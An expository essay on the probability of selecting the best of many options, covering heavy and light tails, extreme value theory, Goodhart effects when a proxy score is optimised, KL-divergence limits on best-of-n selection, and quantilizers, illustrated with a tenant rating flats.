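# What selecting the best of very many options implies for the value of its parts

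## Option spaces, scores and sub-objectives

Employers, funding agencies and buyers often rate each option on several counts, add up the ratings and choose the option with the highest total. The winner has a high total, but how good it is on any single count is a question for probability theory, because the answer depends on how the ratings vary across the options, whether they vary together, and how many options there were. The same question arises when the total is only an estimate, such as a test mark, and someone wants to know the true value behind it.

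A tenant is choosing between ten flats. She gives each flat up to ten points for a low price and up to ten for quiet.

| Flat | Low price | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| C | 8 | 7 | **15** |
| D | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| E | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| F | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| G | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| H | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| I | 1 | **10** | 11 |
| J | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Flat C has the highest total, 15 points, but three other flats are quieter. The quietest, flat I, is also the most expensive of the ten, and its total is four points lower. The flats average 6 points for quiet and flat C scores 7, so choosing by total gained this tenant one point of quiet over the average for a flat picked at random. If she had chosen for quiet alone, she would have gained four.

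Now let the list grow to ten thousand flats, or a million. The best total climbs as the list gets longer, but the table is no guide to what happens to quiet. The winner might be cheap and quiet in about equal measure, or it might be absurdly cheap and no quieter than a flat taken at random. (A scale that stops at ten would hide the difference, since the best flats on a very long list would simply collect full marks. The scores below have no ceiling except where one is mentioned.)

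### Options, scores and selection

The *option space* is the set of everything the chooser could pick, and it can be very large. Much of the literature on option spaces is labelled Goodhart's law, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from a large set of proposals, which may be research papers, strategic plans or the numerical settings of a neural network. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers all documents 10,000 bits long, or about 1,250 characters of plain text. The number of such documents has more than 3,000 digits.

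A *reference distribution* gives every option a probability, and so describes an option that nobody has selected. Words like "average" and "extreme" have a meaning only relative to this distribution, because the set of options alone does not determine what an ordinary member looks like. For the flats, the natural choice is to make every flat on the list equally likely. The choice is much less obvious for documents. If all strings of bits are equally likely, nearly every draw is gibberish, while a distribution over what competent writers produce would make sensible documents common. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* remarks that the essay leaves its distribution implicit, and guesses that it might be some preference for simple solutions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang allow for elaborate distributions, such as the one over networks produced by some 100,000 steps of training from random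 starting values.

The *score*, U, is the number by which the chooser selects. The *sub-objective*, V, is the part of the score whose value at the selected option is in question, and the *remainder*, W, is the rest:

U = V + W

For a tenant who asks about quiet, V is the points for quiet and W the points for price. V and W include any weights, so if quiet counts double, V is twice the rating for quiet. With five components instead of two, W is the sum of the other four. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead write M = G + ξ, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write X for the remainder. Anyone can define W as U − V, so writing U as V + W assumes nothing by itself, though *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concedes that W may be an unnatural thing to single out. Claims about how W behaves do add assumptions, and the most common is that V and W are independent, meaning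 that knowing one gives no information about the other. This assumption fails in the table, where the cheap flats tend to be noisy, as they do in most towns.

Two models of selection cover most of the theory. In *best-of-n selection*, the chooser draws n options independently from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest U. Statisticians call that option's V the *concomitant* of the highest score, because it accompanies a ranking by U rather than by V. The aim is to find its expected value, which is the winner's average V over many repetitions of the search, each with n new options.

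In *threshold selection* the chooser picks at random among the options whose score U exceeds a threshold t, and the quantity of interest is E[V | U > t], the expected V of the option picked. If the tenant accepts any flat with more than 11 points, then C, F and J qualify and their quiet averages 7. Kwa and colleagues note that this could model a satisficing agent, which acts at random among the acceptable options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead set the threshold so that a share α of the options remains, such as the top 1%. They also track the correlation between U and V among the remaining options, which bears on whether a still higher score would be worth having.

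Best-of-n selection is threshold selection with the runner-up's score as the threshold, so conclusions about one usually carry over to the other. If the runner-up in a best-of-n search has score s, the winner's score has exactly the same distribution as a random score above s. This follows from the formulas for ordered samples that Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011) derive in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*.

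### Two readings of the remainder

In the tenant's case, W is something she wants and U is the flat's true worth to her. A low price is a goal, just as quiet is.

W can also be error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of an institution that wants to reward good scientists but cannot measure merit directly, so it counts citations. Here V is merit, U is the citation count, and W is whatever else raises or lowers the count. Kwa and colleagues consider language models trained towards a reward learned from people's ratings. In their case, V is the true usefulness of an answer, and W is the learned reward's error in measuring it.

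The same mathematics applies to both readings because the expected V of the selected option depends only on the joint distribution of V and W and on the selection rule, not on whether anybody values W. Suppose the tenant cares only about quiet, and the "low price" column holds the errors of a faulty sound meter. Flat C is still selected, and its quiet is still 7.

The value of the result does differ between the two tenants. The tenant who wants a low price has a flat worth 15 points to her, because the 8 points for price make up for the quiet she went without. The tenant with the faulty meter has a flat worth 7 points, although her reading is 15. Even if she subtracts the 5.1 points by which the meter reads too high on average, she expects 9.9, which is still too much. The *Optimizer's curse* concerns such overestimates of the chosen option.

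### Light and heavy tails

Selection from very many options draws on the far end of the distribution of U, so how fast the tails of V and W fall matters more than the shape of their distributions near their averages. The tail of a random quantity X is the probability P(X > x) for large x.

*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, classifies distributions by comparing them with the exponential distribution, for which P(X > x) = e^(−μx) with some positive rate μ. X is *heavy-tailed* if, for every positive μ, the ratio P(X > x) / e^(−μx) has no upper bound as x increases. Otherwise X is *light-tailed*. The exponential distribution is the borderline case and counts as light-tailed. The definition concerns only large positive values, so a quantity can have a heavy right tail and a light left one.

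A slightly stronger property is often more convenient in proofs. X is *subexponential* if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞.

The factor of 2 arises because the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds a high x is very nearly 2·P(X > x). If the sum of the two exceeds x no more often than that, a large sum almost always comes from one large draw. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, illustrates the contrast with fifty students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, many of them are probably a little over six feet tall. If they have 1,025,000 Instagram followers between them, one student is probably a celebrity.

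According to *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011), Čistjakov showed in 1964 that all subexponential distributions are heavy-tailed. The distinction rarely matters in applications because, as *The principle of a single big jump* points out, the subexponential class includes all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use. Another branch of statistics uses "subexponential" in nearly the opposite sense, for tails that fall at least as fast as an exponential.

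Four distributions are enough for most examples. The *normal* distribution is the bell curve, with a density proportional to e^(−x²/2) when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The *exponential* distribution with mean 1 has P(X > x) = e^(−x) for x ≥ 0. A *lognormal* quantity has a normally distributed logarithm. The *Pareto* distribution has P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x above a minimum m, where a smaller tail index α means a heavier tail.

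The difference between them shows in how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. Cooke and colleagues imagine someone who has never met a person taller than two metres. One day he will, but the chance that this person is more than four metres tall is practically nil. Hurricane damage, by contrast, can more than double the previous record. The costliest American hurricane before 2005 was Andrew, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars. Katrina then broke the record, at $91 billion.

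If X has passed the threshold t, the chance that it also exceeds 2t is P(X > 2t) / P(X > t). The table gives this chance for two thresholds, one that a draw passes one time in a thousand and one that it passes one time in a million.

| Distribution | Tail | One in 1,000 passes t | One in 1,000,000 passes t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | light | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 10^15 |
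| Exponential | light, on the border | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Lognormal (logarithm with mean 0, standard deviation 1) | subexponential | 1 in 13 | 1 in 39 |
| Pareto with α = 2 | subexponential | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |

For the normal distribution, the chance that a draw above t is also above 2t is close to ½·e^(−3t²/2), which falls rapidly as t rises. Even a much smaller step is unlikely, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calculates that a normal draw at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above it. For the exponential, the chance of doubling is e^(−t), the same as the chance of exceeding t in the first place. For the lognormal, it also falls towards zero, but only about as fast as t^(−0.69). For the Pareto, it is 2^(−α) whatever the value of t, and Wierman states as a theorem that no other distribution is scale-invariant in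 this way.

The same contrast appears when comparing the best of a sample with the second best. Cooke and colleagues compute the probability that the largest of n draws is at least twice the second largest. For the normal distribution, this probability is 23% with ten draws, 1% with fifty and 0.2% with a hundred. For a Pareto distribution with α = 1, it is one half regardless of the number of draws.

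Strictly speaking, the scores in a finite option space cannot be heavy-tailed, however vast the space, because they have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. This definition seems right for practical purposes, since no search through a vast space gets near the maximum.

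### What "predictable" can mean

Someone who calls the quietness of the winning flat predictable may mean only that the average of V at the selected option, taken over many searches, can be calculated beforehand. Individual values can still vary by any amount around that average. If half of all winning flats were silent and the other half were above a nightclub, the predicted average could be exactly right even though no winning flat had that level of quiet.

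A tenant who searches once also needs a narrow spread, so that V at the flat she gets is close to the average with high probability. Whether a spread is narrow enough depends on the size of the average. A spread of two points is small beside an average of 100 but large beside an average of 4, so if the average grows while the spread stays the same, the prediction improves in relative terms.

Sometimes we can only bound a quantity's average after selection. Kwa and colleagues prove such a bound using the *KL divergence*, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of options from the reference distribution. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference distribution, a limit on the KL divergence also puts an upper bound on the quantity's average after selection. The theorem does not determine how far below that bound the average lies.

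In the general case, someone selects on U = V + W, taking either the best of n options or a random option with U above t, where n or t is very large. What is the expected V of the selected option, how widely does V vary around it, and what bounds hold where neither can be calculated? Two benchmarks help in judging an answer: the average V of an unselected option, and the V that the chooser would have got by selecting on V alone. For the ten flats these were 6 and 10, and the winner had 7. With a million flats, the winner's V could be close to the upper benchmark, close to the lower one or even below it, depending on the tails of V and W and on how the two are related.

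## How the best score grows with the number of options

As the list of flats gets longer, the best total improves at a rate that depends on the tail of U. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives this rate for n independent draws from one distribution. The rate shows how far into the tails a search of a given size reaches, but a higher U does not necessarily mean a higher V.

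### Three limiting families

The best of n draws is at most x only if all n draws are. If the draws are independent, then

P(maximum ≤ x) = (1 − P(X > x))^n ≈ e^(−n·P(X > x)),

where the approximation is good once P(X > x) is small. If a single draw exceeds x with probability 10/n, the maximum almost certainly exceeds x too. If that probability is only 0.01/n, the maximum almost certainly does not. The maximum therefore lies somewhere near the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a general version of this. If Z is the maximum, then P(X > Z) is the chance that a fresh draw beats it, and n times this chance approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1. The result holds for any continuous distribution whose tail keeps falling.

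The shape of the maximum's distribution depends on the distribution of the options. Suppose we subtract a suitable centre from the maximum and divide by a suitable width, both of which may change with n. If the result approaches a limiting distribution as n grows, that limit belongs to one of three families. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) traces the theory to Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and to Gnedenko, who proved in 1943 which distributions lead to which family. The table follows the review *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019).

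| Family | P(rescaled maximum ≤ z) | Distributions that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | e^(−e^(−z)) | normal, exponential, lognormal |
| Fréchet | e^(−z^(−α)) for z > 0 | Pareto and other power-law tails |
| Weibull | e^(−(−z)^β) for z < 0 | uniform, and others that reach an upper limit in a similar way |

For the exponential distribution, the maximum of n draws has a limiting distribution when centred at ln n with width 1. The probability that the maximum is at most ln n + z is (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which tends to e^(−e^(−z)) as n grows.

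These families do not match the division into light and heavy tails. The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its maximum has the same limiting shape as that of the normal. *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) sets a more general case as an exercise. A few distributions have tails so heavy that no choice of centre and width gives their maximum a limiting shape. Jones's example is a quantity whose logarithm has a Pareto distribution.

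### Growth rates

The next table gives the expected maximum for three standard distributions. The Pareto has α = 3 and a minimum of 1.

| Number of draws | Normal | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one thousand | 3.24 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| one million | 4.86 | 14.4 | 135 |
| one billion | 6.1 | 21.3 | 1,354 |
| Growth rate | √(2 ln n) | ln n | n^(1/3) |

The growth rates come from setting P(X > x) equal to 1/n and solving for x. For the exponential, e^(−x) = 1/n gives x = ln n, so each thousandfold increase in n adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The expected maximum is higher than ln n by 0.577, the mean of the Gumbel distribution. For the Pareto, x^(−3) = 1/n gives x = n^(1/3), so a thousandfold increase in n multiplies the maximum by ten. The expected maximum is 1.354 times n^(1/3).

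The normal takes one more step. Its tail is approximately e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π)), and setting this equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

x²/2 + ln(x√(2π)) = ln n.

For large x the first term dominates, which leaves x ≈ √(2 ln n). This is the right growth rate but a poor estimate, since it gives 5.26 for a million draws. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares a dozen methods of calculation, calls it hopelessly inaccurate for small samples. Lei and colleagues use a centre that takes account of the second term,

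√(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)),

which is 4.77 for a million draws. The expected maximum lies 0.577 widths above the centre, and the width is 1/√(2 ln n), or 0.19. The estimate is then 4.88, close to the true 4.86. Chen and Tyler (1999) offer a shortcut that still works for a billion draws. They take the level that a normal draw stays below with probability 0.5264^(1/n), which comes to 6.07.

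The fit to the Gumbel shape improves very slowly with n. Lei and colleagues derive a leading term for the largest error in the maximum's distribution function. With the centre and width just given, this term is 1.1 percentage points for a million draws and 1.0 for a billion.

The spread of the maximum also depends on the tail, and it determines how well anyone can predict the best score of a single search. For normal draws, the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the maximum a standard deviation of 0.35 for a thousand draws and 0.25 for a million, so someone who searches a million normal options can predict the best score to within about 5%. For exponential draws, the standard deviation stays at about 1.28 however large n becomes. For the Pareto, it is always about two thirds of the mean maximum, so a larger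 search is no easier to predict in relative terms. The mean maximum for a million Pareto options is 135, but the best score in any one search could be far from that.

### The gap between the best and the runner-up

If the runner-up scores s, the winner's score is distributed like a random score above s. The expected gap between them is therefore the average amount by which scores above s exceed s.

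For an exponential distribution with mean 1, this excess averages 1 at every s, because the part of the curve above s is a scaled copy of the whole. The expected gap is therefore exactly 1 for a thousand options or a billion. For a normal distribution, the excess averages roughly 1/s, so the gap shrinks as the number of options grows. Evaluating the exact integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) for the runner-up gives expected gaps of about 0.29, 0.20 and 0.16 for a thousand, a million and a billion options. For a Pareto distribution with α = 3, the excess averages s/2, and the expected gaps for the same numbers of options are 4.5, 45 and 451.

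Settling for the second best of a million options means giving up a fifth of a standard deviation if the scores are normal, and a third of the expected winning score if they are Pareto. As options are added, the gap between the best and second best shrinks if the tail falls faster than an exponential and widens if it falls more slowly. *Density of near-extreme events* finds that the limiting density of options just below the winner also depends on whether the tail falls faster than an exponential, at the same rate or more slowly. The lognormal's tail falls more slowly, so its gaps widen, although it shares the Gumbel limit with the normal.

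### Searching among combinations

Option spaces become vast mainly through combination. With N yes-or-no choices there are 2^N options, so thirty choices already give about a billion and a hundred give 1.3 × 10^30. If every option's score were an independent draw, the formulas above would apply with n = 2^N, and since ln(2^N) = 0.69·N, the best score would grow as follows:

- normal scores: 1.18·√N
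- exponential scores: 0.69·N
- Pareto scores with α = 3: 2^(N/3)

A hundred choices would take the best exponential score to about 70 and the best Pareto score to about 15 billion.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses this calculation in a model of research. In the model, an idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each of N ingredients. Each recipe's productivity is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses the best recipe that researchers have evaluated so far. Jones asks what distribution is needed for productivity to grow by a steady percentage each year, as it roughly has in rich countries.

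An earlier model by Samuel Kortum, published in 1997, let the number of draws grow exponentially along with the number of researchers. Steady growth then requires a Pareto tail. If the number of draws grows at 3% a year, the best draw improves at 3%/α a year. With an exponential tail, the best draw would gain the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth rate would fall toward zero.

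Jones instead lets the number of *ingredients*, N, grow exponentially, so the number of recipes, 2^N, grows far faster. Thin tails are then enough for exponential growth in productivity. With exponential draws, the best productivity is proportional to N and grows at the same percentage rate. With normal draws, it is proportional to √N and grows at half that rate. In general, a tail like e^(−x^β) gives the growth rate of N divided by β. Jones shows that this result does not cover the whole Gumbel family. Lognormal draws make growth accelerate without end. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers fit to human lifespans, has such a thin tail that even with 2^N draws, the best productivity rises by only a constant amount each year.

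The two models make different predictions about how often a new idea beats all the old ones. With a Pareto tail, each record is a large step, improving on the last by some percentage on average, so a constant flow of records sustains growth. With a thin tail, the steps are small, and the flow has to increase exponentially to sustain growth. Kortum's model fitted the patent figures of its day, because American inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 they received 186,000, and foreign inventors received slightly more. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents, based on their wording, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Jones reads this as support for thin tails but acknowledges that changes in patent law may have altered what a patent is, and that breakthroughs were roughly flat from 1950 to 1980. The evidence seems suggestive at best,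 since patent counts could rise for many reasons unrelated to the tail of a distribution.

Thin tails also create a problem for the model. If the gap between the best recipe and the second best stays constant while productivity grows, the leading firm's percentage advantage over its nearest rival shrinks towards zero. Its profit margin and the reward for innovating would shrink too. Jones treats this as a problem for a better theory of competition to solve.

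An obvious objection is that nobody could test 2^N recipes. When Paul Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, his fellow economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Jones replies that researchers can quickly discard bad combinations, much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. This is plausible as a description of research, but it fits badly with the assumption of independent draws. If every recipe's productivity were independent of the others, nobody could use experience with chicken or ice cream to predict the result of combining them. Jones mentions that recipes with many ingredients in common may have correlated productivities. He expects his results to hold if the correlation falls off quickly, but leaves the matter to future work.

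### One hundred choices worth plus or minus one

Treating scores as independent normal draws can overestimate the best one. Suppose each option consists of 100 choices, and each choice adds 1 to the score if made well and subtracts 1 if made badly. Across all 2^100 options, the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and their histogram looks like a bell curve. If we treat them as 2^100 independent normal draws, √(2 ln n) is 11.8, so the predicted best score is 118. The more accurate formula, with the correction from Lei and colleagues, lowers the prediction to 115. The true maximum is 100, and exactly one option reaches it.

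The problem comes from using the bell curve, which describes ordinary scores very well but extreme ones very badly, as you can see by counting the options at each score.

| Score | Options with this score | Number under the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.37 × 10^28 | 1.37 × 10^28 |
| 60 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| 80 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 1 | 20 million |
| 110 | 0 | 537 |

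The probability of a score of 100x falls roughly as e^(−100·I(x)), where

I(x) = ½[(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)] = x²/2 + x⁴/12 + …

The normal curve keeps only the x²/2 term. At a score of 20, where x = 0.2, the next term adds only 0.013 to an exponent of 2. At a score of 100, the true exponent is 69.3, but the normal curve gives 50. This difference accounts for the factor of 20 million.

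Adding more choices does not reduce this error. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent parts is nearly normal within any fixed number of standard deviations of its mean, because the higher-order terms of the expansion in Sabhapandit's derivation become negligible as the number of parts grows. But the best of 2^N options lies √N standard deviations above the mean, a distance that grows with N, so the theorem does not apply to it. With 400 choices, the normal model predicts a best score of 471, while the true best is 400, which is the same 18% error.

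Assuming independence causes almost no error in this case. If we draw 2^100 times from the correct distribution of scores, we miss the one perfect option with probability 37%, and the best score is then almost certainly 98. The expected maximum is about 99.3.

Treating the options' scores as independent causes a large error when the choices differ in importance. Suppose that choice i adds or subtracts an amount Xᵢ, and that the 100 amounts are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Each option's score is then exactly normal with standard deviation 10, even in the far tail, so independent draws would again give an expected maximum of about 115. But the best option takes the favourable side of every choice, so its score is the sum of the absolute values of the 100 amounts. Each absolute value averages 0.798, so the expected best score is only about 80.

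The scores fall short because the options share their parts. Two options that differ in one choice out of 100 have scores with a correlation of 0.98, and 100 numbers determine all 2^100 scores. The neighbours of a very good option are nearly as good, so high scores come in clusters, and a cluster offers fewer separate chances of a record than the same number of independent draws would. About 800 trillion independent draws, fewer than 2^50, would be enough for an expected maximum of 80.

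Majumdar and colleagues describe the same effect for measurements taken in sequence. If each measurement is correlated only with its neighbours over a stretch of ξ measurements, n measurements behave roughly like n/ξ independent draws. They report that no general theory exists when correlation extends through the whole set, and that each model needs its own calculation.

How much this matters for Jones's model depends on the tail of the distribution. In the example with normal amounts, the best option is on average 0.80·√N standard deviations above the mean, about a third less than the roughly 1.18·√N expected from independent draws. Both grow in proportion to √N, so a prediction about growth rates still holds.

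With heavy tails, treating the options as independent can greatly overstate the best score. Suppose each of the 100 choices offers an amount drawn from the Pareto distribution with α = 3, which the chooser can take or leave. The score of a randomly chosen option then has a Pareto-like tail, and 2^100 independent draws from its distribution would have an expected maximum of about 54 billion. The actual best option takes all 100 amounts, which average 1.5 each, so its expected score is 150.

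## How unusual the selected option is

The best of a million options has a one-in-a-million score, but it need not be that rare in any other respect. Flat C had the highest total of the ten flats, yet three flats were quieter and one was cheaper. Only its combination of ratings was unusual, because no other flat scored more than 6 points for both quietness and price.

Calling a selected option unusual can mean that its score is rare, that some other single feature of it is rare, or that its features are rare only in combination. A large search guarantees a rare score. Whether any single feature is also rare depends on the tails of the features' distributions and on how many features contribute to the score. Selection can shift a feature only so far, and some of the limits hold even for features the chooser never considered.

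### Counting rarity in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay on how to quantify intelligence, proposes a unit for the rarity of a score. Find the share of the reference distribution that scores at least as high as the chosen option, and count how many times you must halve the whole to get down to that share:

bits = log₂(1 / P(U ≥ u)),

where u is the chosen option's score. Yudkowsky calls this number *optimization power*. Flat C comes to 3.3 bits by total, because one flat in ten scores 15 or more. By quiet it comes to only 1.3 bits, because four flats in ten are at least as quiet. The winner of a best-of-n search averages about log₂ n + 0.83 bits, which is 21 bits for a million options.

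The number of bits depends only on the order of the options, not on how far apart their scores are. The best of a million draws has about 21 bits whether the scores are normal or Pareto with α = 3. Its expected score is 4.86 in the normal case and 135 in the Pareto case.

How unusual an option is also depends heavily on the reference distribution. Suppose that one in 2^8,000 of all 10,000-bit documents is readable English. Any readable page then scores at least 8,000 bits against random strings, but it may score almost none against the work of competent writers. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an obvious solution does not impress us, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it, because we compare it with what we could think of without effort.

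Some commenters on the essay objected that the number leaves out the work involved, and one asked why a quantity that ignores the number of trials should be called power. With independent draws, each further bit doubles the number of draws needed. In a structured space, many bits can take little work. If an option consists of 100 choices, each worth plus or minus one, the perfect option is one in 2^100 and so scores 100 bits, but someone who can judge each choice separately will find it after 100 judgements. Yudkowsky replied to a related comment that he was not trying to describe the space relative to a particular search method.

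Another objection is to his claim that a high count is strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter noted that if any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against one, even though chance would do at least as well only once in 1,024 tries. This seems right, but it matters only to someone who doesn't know whether the option was selected.

### Many small shifts or one large one

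Suppose the score is the sum of 10,000 independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. The total then has a standard deviation of 100, and the best of a million options is expected to score 486. That is an average shift of only about 0.05 standard deviations per feature.

We can recognize the winner only by looking at many of its features together. About 5,194 of its 10,000 features are above average, whereas an unselected option has 5,000, give or take 50. No single feature is enough, not even the largest, which averages about 3.90 in the winner and 3.85 in an unselected option.

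How unusual each feature of the selected option is depends on the number of features. With k equally weighted normal features, each feature of the best of a million options is shifted by an average of 4.86/√k standard deviations. With 100 features the shift is about half a standard deviation, and with two it is 3.4, so both of the winner's features are usually rare on their own.

If the features have heavy-tailed distributions instead, the winner usually stands out because of a single extreme feature. When each of the 10,000 features has a Pareto distribution with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, the largest of the ten billion draws across a million options averages about 2,900. The totals of ordinary options have a standard deviation of only 87, so the winner is nearly always the option with the largest single draw, or one with a draw almost as large. Its other 9,999 features average 1.5, as they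 do in any option.

If V is one particular feature out of the 10,000, its expected value in the winning option is higher by about 0.29, at 1.8 instead of 1.5. This average predicts V poorly in any single search, because the rise comes from the one search in 10,000 where V is the extreme feature and its value is in the thousands. In the other 9,999, a different feature is extreme and V is ordinary. If the features were normally distributed, the small rise would come from a slight shift in V's whole distribution.

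### The most probable option and the typical one

Every exact combination of 10,000 features is rare, including that of an unselected option. Low probability is therefore not enough to make a combination unusual, and judging by it can even lead to the wrong conclusion. To call a combination unusual, we need some property that most options share and the option with that combination lacks.

If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for 13% of all outcomes. In 94% of cases, the number of tails is between 5 and 15. The most probable sequence is therefore unusual in its number of tails.

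Information theorists use the term *typical set* for the sequences whose probabilities are close to those of the sequences a source usually produces. A long run of tosses of a biased coin will almost certainly produce a sequence in this set, but the single most probable sequence lies outside it.

The same thing happens with the 10,000 normal features. The option with the highest probability density has exactly the average value on every feature, so the sum of its squared features is zero. For ordinary options this sum is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 141. For the best of a million options it is about 10,023, well within the normal range. Someone who chose the single most probable option to avoid anything strange would therefore get something far less typical than the winner of a large search.

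### How far a cost can rise

Options can have drawbacks that the score leaves out. The tenant who scores flats only on price and quiet might choose a damp one. If damp is unrelated to price and quiet, the flat she selects is as likely to be damp as any other. Even if she doesn't know how damp relates to her score, she can still put an upper limit on the risk.

If harm is never negative, selecting the best of n drawn options raises the expected harm at most n-fold. The selected option is one of the n, so its harm cannot exceed their total harm, which averages n times the expected harm of a single draw.

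If the chooser instead picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, the expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q, because each option in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before and every other option is never picked. For example, picking from the top 1% multiplies the expected harm by at most 100.

Selection can come very close to these limits. Suppose one listing in a million is a forgery that promises a silent flat for almost nothing and so outscores every honest listing. A search through 1,000 listings then picks a forgery almost exactly once in 1,000 times, nearly a thousandfold increase. The limit is useless for common faults. If one flat in 50 is damp, a thousandfold increase would put the probability far above 1, so the rule doesn't exclude every winner being damp.

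### The KL divergence of a search

For features whose tails are not too heavy, the KL divergence gives a limit that is often much tighter. Write Q for the probability of an option under the reference distribution and P for its probability after selection. Then

KL = the average of ln(P/Q) over selected options.

If selection keeps the top fraction q, every remaining option is 1/q times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q).

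Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the formula for best-of-n selection from the maximum of n exponential draws. The same integral appears if we work with ranks. Let r be the share of options that score below a given option. For an unselected option, r is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's rank is below r only if all n draws are, which has probability r^n, so the winner's rank has density n·r^(n−1). Since the original density was 1, this is also the factor by which selection has changed the probability of an option with rank r. The average of ln r for the winner is −1/n, and therefore

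KL = ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln r] = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For a thousand options this is 5.9 nats, and for a million it is 12.8.

The formula is exact if scores vary continuously and ties have probability zero. In a finite option space it is only an upper bound. If a tenant draws repeatedly from the same ten equally likely flats, the KL divergence can never exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats, while the formula increases without limit with the number of draws. According to Mroueh, most papers on best-of-n selection in language models assumed equality until *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal, Berant and colleagues, 2024) proved the inequality for finite sets. That paper also compared the formula with exact values, which levelled off in its examples.

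### From KL divergence to a limit on the shift

Let X be any feature, measured so that its mean under the reference distribution is zero. For every positive number λ,

λ·(mean of X after selection) ≤ KL + ln E[e^(λX)],

where the expectation E is over the reference distribution. The inequality holds because the right side minus the left is itself a KL divergence, and no KL divergence is negative. It measures the distance from the selected distribution to the reference distribution reweighted in proportion to e^(λX).

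A feature is *sub-Gaussian* if ln E[e^(λX)] is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. For a normal feature the two are equal, and σ is the standard deviation. Substituting this and dividing by λ gives

shift ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it becomes

shift ≤ σ√(2·KL).

This limit applies to the score and to every other sub-Gaussian feature, whether or not the chooser knows about that feature. Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed the limit, because it depends only on the tails under the reference distribution. The table compares the limit with the shift in the score if the score is normally distributed.

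| Options searched | KL (nats) | Largest possible shift | Actual shift of a normal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67σ | 1.54σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 5.06σ | 4.86σ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 19.72 | 6.28σ | 6.09σ |

The actual shift falls short because best-of-n selection also narrows the distribution. Moving a normal distribution up by 3.24 standard deviations without changing its shape takes 5.25 nats. The other 0.66 nats arise mostly because the selected option's score has a standard deviation of 0.35 instead of 1.

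For tails between the normal and the exponential, Mroueh gives a larger limit, σ√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c is a scale that depends on the tail. An exponential feature with mean 1 has σ = c = 1, so selecting the best of a thousand options can raise its mean by at most 9.3. If the feature is the score itself, its mean rises by 6.5.

The KL divergence also explains why the 10,000 normal features moved so little. When features are independent under the reference distribution, their separate KL divergences add up to no more than that of the whole option. Selecting the best of a million options gives a KL divergence of 12.8 nats, or at most 0.00128 nats per feature on average, which limits the average shift to 0.051 standard deviations. The equally weighted score shifted each feature by 0.049 standard deviations. No score could have moved all 10,000 appreciably further, although a different one could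 have moved a single feature by almost five standard deviations.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a decision rule called a *quantilizer* on the 1/q bound. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as ranking the options by expected utility and picking one at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution. That distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. The aim is to gain most of the benefit of selection while limiting the harm from anything the utility function leaves out.

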